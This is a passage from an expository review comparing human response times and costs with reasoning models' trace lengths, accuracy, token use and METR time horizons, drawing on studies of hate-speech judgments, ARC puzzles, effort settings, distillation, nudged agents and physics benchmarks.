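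All seven tasks have right answers, and developers train reasoning models mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task with no right answer. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of made-up social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

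Davidson set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from people's response times. When one post in a pair contains a racist slur and the other contains no slur, readers can decide between them on that difference alone. When both contain the same slur, readers have to consider the topic, the replies and other details. People took 31 percent longer on pairs with matching language, and the models' reasoning traces were 51 to 306 percent longer.

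For single decisions, the correlation between people's response times and the length of reasoning traces was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the same decisions within each of the 28 combinations of language, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging hundreds of decisions removes most of the noise caused by reading speed, distraction and how seriously each person takes the survey. The kinds of decision that slow people down also lengthen the traces, but a trace is nearly useless for predicting how long a particular person will take over a particular pair, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation.

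These 28 averages are better evidence than the seven task averages because the posts shared a format and were similar in length. The correlation was still 0.72 to 0.88 without the pairs that had identical language. Davidson accepts that the models may simply have learned to write more about close comparisons. Even so, their traces could help a moderation team decide which cases a person should check.

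*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* used a task with right answers but few outward signs of difficulty. Its 120 participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations of what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the worse one is that he jumped up in front of everyone. The stories have no recognisable form that marks them as hard, whereas a model could learn that certain forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever one appears.

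Item length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. After controlling for item length, the correlations between reasoning-trace length and response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

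The models also tended to fail on the same stories as people. People were right 48 percent of the time on the stories R1 got wrong, compared with 83 percent on the rest.

The study also suggests that one trace per problem is a noisy measure. For gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, averaging 25 traces sampled at temperature 1 raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Researchers routinely average response times over many people but often take a single trace from each model at temperature 0. Models are also more likely to get stuck in loops at that temperature. Some published correlations may therefore understate how closely reasoning length tracks human response time.

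Visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, gave a less human-like result in 2026. People's response times and reasoning models' traces both grew with the number of objects. But each added object usually slows people more when the target is absent, because they can stop as soon as they find a target, whereas the models' traces grew faster when the target was present. This difference in slopes is more telling than the shared growth, as slopes also were in Sternberg's memory experiment.

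### Long attempts that succeed and long attempts that fail

When two people find a puzzle hard, one may give up early and the other may continue for an hour. A correlation across puzzles doesn't distinguish them well, because both spend longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) therefore compares successful with failed attempts at the same problem, using data released by de Varda and colleagues.

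A hypothetical example shows why the problem has to stay the same. Ten people and ten models each attempt two puzzles, and in both groups eight solve the easy one and two solve the hard one.

| | Easy puzzle, solved | Easy puzzle, failed | Hard puzzle, solved | Hard puzzle, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average time | 60 s | 45 s | 120 s | 90 s |
| Models, average trace | 1,500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |

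On either puzzle alone, people who succeeded spent a third longer than those who failed, while the models' failed attempts were a third longer than their successful ones. Pooling the two puzzles reverses the result for people, with failures averaging 81 seconds and successes 72, because most of the failures come from the hard puzzle, on which people spent longer. The models also spent more on the hard puzzle, so a correlation across puzzles would suggest that people and models behave alike, despite this difference.

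Wang separated the two influences with a regression,

$$\log t_i = \gamma_{\text{item}} + \beta c_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the time or trace length of attempt $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The term $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ gives every puzzle its own typical duration, $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains, and $\beta$ is the slope of interest. In the invented example, $\beta$ is +0.29 for people and −0.29 for models.

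On 400 real ARC puzzles, the slope was +0.24 for people and −0.23 for models. People who solved a puzzle spent about 27 percent longer on it than those who failed, while models' failed traces were about 26 percent longer than their successful ones. When Wang pooled the puzzles, people's successes and failures took almost the same time, because two opposing tendencies nearly cancelled out.

The human slope doesn't necessarily mean that spending longer on a task helps people solve it. The data don't identify the participants, so the slope compares different people, and careful people may both take longer and solve more. People also had to draw their answers by editing a grid, and a correct grid may need more clicks than a wrong one made with little effort. When Wang took the number of edits into account, the slope fell by about half, to +0.125. A model's reasoning trace ends before the model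 writes its final answer, so the trace contains nothing quite like those clicks.

The slope for models has similar limits. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the regression mostly compares different models on a puzzle rather than different attempts by one model. The models also failed most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 237 of its 298 scored puzzles wrong.

On the everyday judgments, the human slope was again positive, although uncertain (+0.10, p = 0.09), and the models' slope was again negative (−0.33). On the comparison task, however, both slopes were positive when Wang analysed people and models separately (+0.42 for people and +0.31 for models), so models too wrote more when they succeeded. When Wang analysed them together, the models' slope became −0.50.

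The joint analysis assumes that a harder problem lengthens people's times and models' traces by the same proportion. People made nearly all the attempts, so each problem's typical duration mostly reflects their times. If a problem slows people but not models, the mismatch can distort the models' slope. The separate analyses therefore seem safer, but each model made only five to eight mistakes, so neither analysis is strong evidence.

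Wang suggests that people and models may differ in how they decide whether to continue. In theory, another step of thinking is worthwhile if

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)] > \kappa,$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the expected value of stopping now with the best available answer, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an expectation, and $\kappa$ is the cost of one more step. A person who sees no way forward can save time by giving up. A model may continue because it overestimates what another step will achieve, or because its training rewarded features of long responses apart from whether they were correct. Its failed ARC traces contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length, and its failed traces on the comparison task repeated themselves more.

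This may also help explain why the reasoning models in the oral-surgery exam took longer on the questions they got wrong. Difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole reason, at least on ARC, because the difference between right and wrong answers remained when the puzzle was the same.

### Three letters and three replies

Dujmović's letter compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. A letter from Y. Hu suggested that reasoning traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without recording how it reaches the answer. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the traces to see what happened.

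| Objection | Reply from de Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Dujmović: correlated behaviour doesn't show that two systems share a mechanism. | The match in cost is a fact that needs explaining, whether or not the mechanism is the same. |
| Y. Hu: a trace may not record the computation behind the answer. | A trace can be unfaithful and its length can still account for the cost of human thinking. |
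| Vankov and colleagues: changing the trace hardly affects accuracy, so the correlation isn't causal. | Traces are linked to accuracy, and their length follows known sources of difficulty. |

There is less disagreement over Dujmović's objection than the titles of the letters suggest. As Hu and Wang describe it, de Varda and colleagues place the match at the "rational" level, meaning people and models both adapt their effort to what a problem demands. They don't claim the two follow the same steps, which would be strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense. A bird and a car both take longer to make a longer journey, and it is reasonable to ask why even though they move in different ways. The reply gives up the stronger interpretation, though, and readers who see a headline about models thinking like people may not notice.

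The reply to Y. Hu is logically right, because the length of a trace can be useful even if its content is inaccurate. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the model reaches the right answer, so his group never treated them as transcripts of the computation. But length is useful only if it depends on the difficulty of a problem and not just on the writer's habits. Vankov and colleagues set out to test whether it does.

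### Turning the trace down and taking it away

Some reasoning models have an effort setting that is meant to control how much they reason. Vankov and colleagues gave six of the original tasks to gpt-oss-120b at its low, medium and high settings, and also with the reasoning trace removed. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. They argue that a shorter trace should have led to more mistakes if reasoning tokens did the same work that people do during their response time.

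This test is weak when the problems are easy for the model. All the reasoning models in Wang's reanalysis got nearly every sum right. A model that can add two small numbers in one forward pass will be just as accurate without its trace, as most adults can add 3 and 4 without writing anything down.

But if a model would have given the same answer without a trace, it didn't need the trace to reach that answer. The trace can still be longer for harder problems. Similarly, someone who adds two numbers in her head and then checks the result on paper will spend longer checking long numbers, even though her answer didn't depend on the check. So the experiment casts doubt on the idea that tokens measure the work needed to solve these problems, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

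Vankov and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models on examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and that the models now reproduce this pattern. In a comparison using only 12 problems, they also found that gpt-oss-120b wrote about as many tokens for sums with two-digit numbers as for sums with one-digit numbers, while people took longer over the two-digit ones.

Hu and Wang followed up both points with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They used all 168 sums to test four contrasts between easier and harder versions from de Varda and colleagues' reply: addition versus subtraction, no carrying versus carrying, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. They tested each contrast with sums written in digits and in words, on both models and at all three effort settings. The harder version had longer traces in 47 of the 48 resulting comparisons.

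That is less evidence than 48 separate successes would be, because the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces on arithmetic. The three settings therefore come close to counting the same 16 contrasts three times. Those 16 come from four kinds of difficulty and two models of the same family. Some contrasts are also easy to pass. For example, a model that merely copies out the sum will write more for three numbers than for two.

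Carrying is a better test because it doesn't change the length of the problem. For example, 27 + 15 requires carrying and 21 + 15 doesn't. People were reliably slower when carrying in sums written in digits (p = 0.007), but not in sums written in words (p = 0.26). At all three settings, the larger model wrote reliably more for digit sums that required carrying, but the smaller model didn't. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing at length would not produce such a specific pattern. This is their best evidence against that explanation, but it rests on one contrast in one model. Carrying may also have about the same effect in both formats, even though the effect is significant only for digits.

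Hu and Wang also tested whether a higher effort setting makes the reasoning traces more human-like. Across the six tasks and two models, the average correlation between trace length and people's response times was almost the same at every setting (0.570, 0.567 and 0.562, on a scale used for averaging correlations). They conclude that models learn during training how to divide their tokens among problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total.

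If the arithmetic traces never reached the length ceiling, that would explain why they were about the same length at low and high effort. The experiment would then have changed almost nothing on those tasks, so we would expect the correlation to stay the same. Trace length changed more on the logic and comparison tasks, but still little compared with the differences between tasks.

The Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for an effect of the setting against no effect, were between 0.41 and 0.43. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a factor of 0.41 lowers the probability of an effect to 29%. This favours no effect, but moderate evidence usually requires a factor below one third. With only 12 pairs of correlations to compare, the test could not have been very sensitive.

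Even a setting that changed the traces a great deal might leave the correlation alone. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of response time. If high effort doubles every trace, then

$$\log(2C) = \log 2 + \log C,$$

where $C$ is the original length. Every point moves by the same amount and the correlation stays exactly the same. Only a setting that lengthened some traces proportionally more than others could change it. A stable correlation therefore can't show that the tokens do useful work, since it would be just as stable if the extra tokens were padding.

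Wang proposes an experiment that would come closer to settling whether extra reasoning tokens help. It would give the same model the same problem many times, with randomly assigned token limits, and measure accuracy at each limit. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, the extra tokens help, but if it levels off while the traces keep growing, most of the later tokens do not. The model would have to fail some of the problems, which rules out most of the sums.

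### Learning to reason from another model's traces

Developers often make a small reasoning model by training it on traces written by a larger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek-R1 learned largely from rewards for correct answers, whereas a distilled model learns to reproduce R1's text. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared R1 with six models distilled from it. (The title's first Chinese phrase refers to a man who copied the way people walked in the city of Handan and forgot how to walk himself.)

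They measured how well the length of each model's reasoning matched people's response times within the same six tasks that Hu and Wang used.

| Model | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning training | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Six ordinary assistants matched to them | 0.53 | 85.7% |

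The distilled models solved more problems than ordinary assistants of the same sizes, but the length of their reasoning was a worse predictor of how hard people found the problems (p = 0.011). Because the sizes matched, size can't explain this difference, though it might explain some of the gap between R1 and the much smaller distilled models.

This result counts against the explanation Vankov and colleagues suggest. If models acquire the human-like pattern by copying examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, then training on R1's traces should work well. Yet the distilled models matched people less well than assistants that had never had this training. Small models may copy badly, or R1's traces on its training problems may have followed human difficulty less closely than its traces on these tasks, but copying long solutions evidently isn't enough.

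Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to reinforcement learning, which rewards a long trace only if it leads to a correct answer, but their own figures suggest that it plays a smaller role. DeepSeek-V3 had a correlation of 0.56 without reasoning training, and the ordinary assistants had 0.53 when told to think step by step. Most of the match was therefore present before reasoning training, much as de Varda and colleagues found with R1's predecessor. Perhaps any model that writes out its working needs more text for problems with more steps, and people need more time for those problems too.

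Hu and colleagues' explanation for the drop doesn't quite work either. They report that distillation makes a model use about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer, whatever the task, and conclude that distilled models lengthen their answers by a fixed factor regardless of difficulty. But multiplying the length of every answer by 2.44 wouldn't change the correlation with people's times. Distillation must have lengthened the reasoning more on some problems than on others, and averages don't show that variation.

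One possible explanation for the distilled models' weaker match with human response times is that they get stuck in loops. Hu and colleagues took a single trace per problem at a temperature of 0, and a looping model can write thousands of tokens about an easy sum. With gpt-oss-20b, averaging 25 traces at a higher temperature raised the correlation by 0.14, so sampling the distilled models the same way may recover some of the match.

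## Accuracy weighed against money, time and computation

Suppose two people take the same memory test. One gets 85 percent right at 0.6 seconds per item, and the other gets 92 percent right at 0.9 seconds. The scores don't show who has the better memory, because the first person might also reach 92 percent by slowing down. Models can also raise their accuracy by writing a longer reasoning trace or by answering several times and keeping the most common answer. An accuracy figure therefore describes a system at one level of effort. A fair comparison needs a curve for each side showing how accuracy changes with time or cost.

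### How psychologists trace the curve

To produce this curve, experimenters have to set the response time themselves. Sorting a person's answers into fast and slow ones doesn't work, because people answer easy items quickly, so the fast answers may well be the more accurate ones. One method is a deadline, where participants know in advance that they have, say, half a second for every item in a block. Another is a response signal, where a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment after the item appears and participants must answer at once. Experimenters vary the delay before the tone to measure how much people have worked out by each moment.

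Accuracy usually stays at chance for a few tenths of a second, rises quickly and then levels off. Psychologists often describe this shape with

$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta,$$

where $d'$ is the sensitivity measure from the n-back task. Accuracy leaves chance at time $\delta$, climbs at a rate set by $\beta$, and would reach $\lambda$ with unlimited time.

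Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, both start to perform above chance at 0.3 seconds. Ana's sensitivity rises quickly to a low maximum ($\beta = 5$, $\lambda = 2$), while Ben's rises slowly to a higher one ($\beta = 2$, $\lambda = 3$). Ana is ahead when they have half a second to answer (1.26 against 0.99), but Ben is ahead when they have two seconds (2.90 against 2.00). A study that reports one accuracy and one time per system, like the oral-surgery exam, gives only one point on each curve, so it can't show whether the curves cross.

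### Stopping a model while it reasons

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) traced such curves for reasoning models. They cut a reasoning trace after a fixed number of tokens, closed it, and checked which answer option the model then gave the highest probability. If the model had already finished by then, they kept its own answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

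| Reasoning allowed | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| No cut | 76.8% |

The curve levels off much like the human one, but it starts far above chance because the model can answer many of these questions in one forward pass. When Carlon and colleagues swapped in a reasoning trace from a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points, so the gain comes from reasoning about the specific question and not from extra text as such. Their study is close to the experiment Wang proposed, which would vary token limits on the same problems. The tokens evidently help on these questions, unlike on the easy sums in the dispute over reasoning length.

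One advantage of the method over its human counterpart is that a researcher can cut the same trace at 512 tokens and again at 2,048, whereas a person who has already answered an item can't answer it fresh.

Carlon and colleagues then compared effort settings in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. If a low-effort run finished after 400 tokens, for example, they compared it with the first 400 tokens of a high-effort run on the same question. They did this for low and medium effort on the MMLU-Pro questions and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In all eight comparisons, the lower-effort runs were more accurate, by 14.5 to 26.3 points.

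The lower-effort runs' lead at equal token counts does not by itself show that the models reason better at lower effort. Each comparison was made at the point where the lower-effort run had stopped with an answer, when the high-effort run was often still unfinished. To separate the effect of better reasoning from that of finishing sooner, Carlon and colleagues cut every run at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which run had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished added 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead, more than any other group of pairs. Where neither run had finished, none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

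High effort can still give higher final accuracy if the run finishes, so these curves may cross, as Ana's and Ben's do.

Finishing early also made the model confidently wrong more often, which accuracy doesn't measure. The model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21 to 36 percent of the completed lower-effort answers, compared with 0.2 to 11.7 percent for the interrupted high-effort runs. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, the interrupted runs did much better in all eight comparisons.

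People hurry when they know about a deadline, but Qwen3-14B barely did. Carlon and colleagues announced limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens, and the median trace on the science questions grew only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Announcing any limit shortened typical traces by 12 to 17 percent, but did not consistently improve accuracy when traces were cut off at the same point. An instruction to be concise and have a usable answer early worked better. It raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7 to 63.5 percent, though by 2,048 tokens the gain had shrunk to about one percentage point and was uncertain. The human experiment with the unpredictable tone is probably the best comparison for this model, since advance notice of a deadline hardly changed what the model did.

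### The price of a correct answer

Nobody can convert a token into a second of human thought, but both have a price. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct answer as

$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{C}{R},$$

where $C$ is the cost of one attempt and $R$ is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, it takes $1/R$ of them on average to get the first success, and each costs $C$.

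If a model costs \$0.02 per attempt and is right half the time, and a person costs \$1 per attempt and is right 90 percent of the time, a correct answer costs \$0.04 from the model and \$1.11 from the person. The model therefore looks almost 28 times cheaper.

That calculation assumes that somebody spots every wrong answer for free and asks again. Suppose nobody does, and each undetected error causes a loss $L$. The expected total for one answer is then

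$$C + (1-R)L.$$

| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | \$0.02 | \$1.00 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per correct answer, with free checking | \$0.04 | \$1.11 |
| Expected total per answer, if each undetected error costs \$5 | \$2.52 | \$1.50 |

The person becomes cheaper than the model once an undetected error costs more than \$2.45. If someone has to check every attempt, the model stays cheaper per correct answer until a check costs about \$1.20, which is more than the person charges to solve the problem.

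An average accuracy of 50 percent can also mean that the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Asking again then doesn't help, and the cost per correct answer is infinite for the unsolved half. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost for each problem separately and use a human expert wherever that is cheaper. With the invented prices above, the average cost would be about \$0.57 per problem instead of \$0.04. Even that is slightly optimistic, because the buyer would have to know in advance which problems to send to the expert.

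Their own results show how much the human fallback matters. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, OpenAI's o3-mini brought the expected cost down from \$20 for a person alone to \$2.03. An attempt by o3-mini cost about two cents, so nearly all of the \$2.03 must be the pay of the person who solves what the model never got right. (o3-mini came out in January 2025, and the prices of all the models in the study are long out of date.)

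The human prices are much rougher than the model prices. Erol and colleagues got the \$20 by dividing the contest's three hours by its 15 problems, which gives 12 minutes each, and applying a tutor's rate of \$100 an hour. They assumed that the expert always succeeds. For GPQA Diamond, they got \$58 per question by multiplying the \$100 an hour that experts earned for writing and checking the questions by the 35 minutes that skilled non-experts spent on each one. Someone in the right field might well be faster, and therefore cheaper.

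The comparison also depends on wages. At Indian pay rates, the human cost is at most \$4.55 for the contest problem and about \$29 for the science question. The ranking of the models changed little, shifting slightly towards the cheap, error-prone ones because it was less expensive to have a person step in when a model failed. The change in pay alone, however, greatly altered the size of a model's advantage over people.

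Erol and colleagues also show how to game their formula. They told a small model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA Diamond, this cost about \$0.0002 per correct answer, compared with \$8.07 for the best real system with its human fallback. But only one guess in four is right, and a buyer can't tell which. If an undetected error costs \$5, errors add an average of \$3.75 to the cost of each guess, which is more than the cost per answer of either the model or the person in the table.

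### Agents that earn like people and choose differently

Measuring cost per correct answer requires a definition of success, and a poor definition can hide how a system succeeds. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested 14 models on a game that an earlier study had used with people. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers a choice without removing any of them, such as a pre-ticked box.

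In the game, the player sees a table in which each column is a basket, each row is a type of prize, and the numbers in the cells are hidden. The player can uncover any number of cells, spending a few points on each, and then picks a basket. The player earns the value of that basket minus the points spent. For each kind of nudge, the models played about 300 to 340 rounds of a text version, using commands to uncover cells and choose a basket.

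One nudge was a default basket, which the player could accept or decline at the start. People chose this basket 51 percent of the time when it wasn't offered as a default and 88 percent of the time when it was. With the offer, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini chose it 99 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted it in every round.

This barely showed in earnings. When a default was offered, people's average rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. The default was the basket with the most prizes, which was usually a good choice, so an agent that accepted it without looking did as well as one that thought about it.

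Another version of the game suggested a basket at random. People took an early suggestion 35 percent of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often. People earned 171 points with early suggestions and 174 with late ones, about the same as they earned without suggestions. Most models earned between 137 and 166.

Another version made one row cheaper to look at. People started with that row 94 percent of the time when it held the most valuable prize, but only 57 percent of the time when it didn't. In rounds where it didn't, Gemini 1.5 Pro always started with the cheaper row, and o3 Mini did so 93 percent of the time.

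Cherep and colleagues also uncovered six cells for free at the start of some rounds. People earned 163 points when all six were chosen at random, 170 when three of them held the most extreme values, and 175 when an optimising program had picked those three. Most of the stronger models improved similarly. GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 whichever cells were uncovered, below the 150 points a player gets by choosing at random. It tended to pay to uncover whole rows and columns, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered very few cells before choosing.

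The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on defaults, suggestions or the cheap row. These models ran at their providers' standard reasoning-effort settings, so Cherep and colleagues also varied the effort. At minimal effort, GPT-5 accepted the default 99 percent of the time. With more reasoning, it accepted the default less often, but in the default game low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost over 100 times as much.

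Paying for more effort didn't consistently make the models behave more like people. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all accepted defaults less often than people did. At low effort, GPT-5 accepted 60 percent of early suggestions, while people accepted 35 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more drawn to the misleading cheap row as its effort increased. A model can match the human rate for defaults at one effort setting and for suggestions at another, so anyone claiming that it responds to nudges "like people" has to specify the setting and the nudge.

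Someone who looked only at earnings with defaults would see little reason to pay 30 times as much for the extra reasoning. It is useful when the default is bad, but a user may not discover that until an agent has accepted it. The models here date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The mismatch between payoff and behaviour is a measurement problem that a newer model doesn't remove.

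### A day of physics for under three dollars

The cost comparisons so far use short tasks. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. They estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one, and physicists from neighbouring specialties considerably longer. Five AI agents (models with tools such as web search and the ability to run programs) attempted each problem once, and the table shows four of them. The cost per correct answer is an agent's total bill divided by the number of problems it solved.

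| Agent | Solved, of 50 | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer | Tokens read and written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | \$2.33 | \$2.37 | 37 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | \$4.81 | \$5.23 | 211 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | \$1.90 | \$2.79 | 607 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | \$0.75 | \$1.39 | 1,026 million |

DeepSeek had the lowest cost per correct answer, but it got nearly half of the problems wrong. GPT-6 Astra is cheaper once each wrong answer costs more than about \$3.60, and a physicist who spends a few minutes on a false result loses more than that. DeepSeek used 27 times as many tokens as Astra but cost a third as much, so ranking the two agents by tokens reverses their ranking by money.

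At the \$100 an hour that Erol and colleagues use for graduate-level science, an eight-hour day costs \$800, more than 300 times Astra's \$2.37. The human figure is an estimate, not the result of a timed experiment, but no plausible correction would close the gap. For one problem, about black holes, the estimate is based on a physicist who took about a day to adapt a calculation from their own earlier paper. Chandra and colleagues think other experts would have needed several days, because they would have had to reconstruct the original calculation first.

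Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the physicists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and once they corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right. A fair figure for expert accuracy on such problems is therefore below the 100 percent usually assumed, though nobody has measured it.

The comparison covers calculations that a person has already defined. Chandra and colleagues point out that someone must first choose a worthwhile problem and turn it into something that can be calculated, which takes judgment. In their experience, current agents do this poorly. The \$2.37 does not include the physicist's time for this step.

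### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses human working time as its scale of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the human completion time of the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

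$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $t$ is the time people need for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and an invented $b$ of 0.9, the model would succeed on 81 percent of eight-hour tasks and 19 percent of 200-hour tasks.

A horizon of 40 hours refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The horizontal axis uses people's time to measure difficulty, whereas Carlon and colleagues plotted a model's accuracy against its own effort. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), people have often misinterpreted the chart. The horizon doesn't account for money either, so a model that costs \$10 to run on a task and one that costs \$1,000 can have the same horizon.

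Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's o3 reached nearly two hours in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Models did worse on new tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

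According to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, people in the original study had at most eight hours per task and earned extra for speed or success, while the models had no time limit and a large token allowance. The rules therefore pushed people to work quickly but let the models use more time and computation to improve their accuracy.

METR sets a task's length as the typical time of the people who succeeded, which leaves out the hours of those who failed. Suppose two programmers finish a task in four hours each and two others give up after six hours each. Together they worked 20 hours for two successes, or ten hours per success, but METR would count it as a four-hour task. This is the difference between $C$ and $C/R$, applied to people. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts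 raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

Differences between people create a larger uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as big as the usual spread between individuals would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human times are more often guesses for long tasks than for shorter ones. The doubling time is much less uncertain, and changed by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This is expected, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon equally and doesn't change the rate of growth.

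The time people need for a task is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a linear relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time is still a good guide to difficulty across tasks that range from seconds to days.

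Horizons measured on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from METR's measure to estimate the horizons at which models should succeed 80 percent of the time. These estimates were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI gives for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, but it seems at least as likely that they are roughly right about tasks with a clear, checkable result, and that much of the work inside a company isn't like that. Reports of a horizon therefore need to describe the tasks, just as reports of accuracy need to state the level of effort.

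### What the price leaves out

A company can change the price of a model while the computation stays the same. Chandra and colleagues ran a fifth agent, based on the Chinese model GLM 5.3, on a subscription that cost \$180 for two rounds of the 50 problems. At the provider's rates per token, the same work would have cost \$683. Readers cannot tell from either figure what the provider spent on chips and electricity, and a company may sell below cost to win customers. For a scientific comparison, it is better to report tokens and, where possible, estimated operations alongside the price, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

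The price of one more answer also needn't include training. If training costs $F$ and the model gives $N$ answers in its lifetime, each answer's share is $F/N$. A training bill of \$100 million comes to one cent per answer over ten billion answers, and to one dollar over 100 million. Someone deciding whether to use an existing model can ignore this share, but someone estimating what it takes to produce the ability can't. Leaving out training also affects the comparison with people on the physics problems. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 of the 50, apparently because it had memorised much of the literature in training. An expert would have to look up the formulas, and that time counts towards the expert's day.

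A consistent comparison would then also have to include the cost of the expert's education. Economists can estimate this cost, but the result depends on how many other uses of that education they spread it over.

Running a model four times in parallel costs four times as much as running it once but takes about as long. Erol and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among three or four answers saved no money in any of six tests, because the gain in accuracy was too small to offset the cost of the extra attempts. They note that the same vote could be well worth using if delay is the main concern. Teams of people can work in parallel too, so a model with 100 attempts and one person with a single attempt are at very different points on their curves.

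Energy looks like a more neutral unit, since a watt-hour is the same in a brain and in a data centre, but the result depends on what is counted. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a resting body on about 100, so a 12-minute problem takes 4 watt-hours for the brain alone or 20 for the whole person. A model that used 5 watt-hours on the same problem would use more energy than the brain but less than the body. Counting the person's computer and heated office would favour the model further. But the person would have used nearly all of that energy anyway. If only the extra energy for solving the problem is counted, the person's figure is close to zero and the model uses far more.

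The model's figure depends just as much on what is counted. It can cover only the chips, or also the cooling, the idle machines and a share of the training. Such comparisons remain disputed largely because people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about what to include.

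## Tests of whether similar answers come from similar processes

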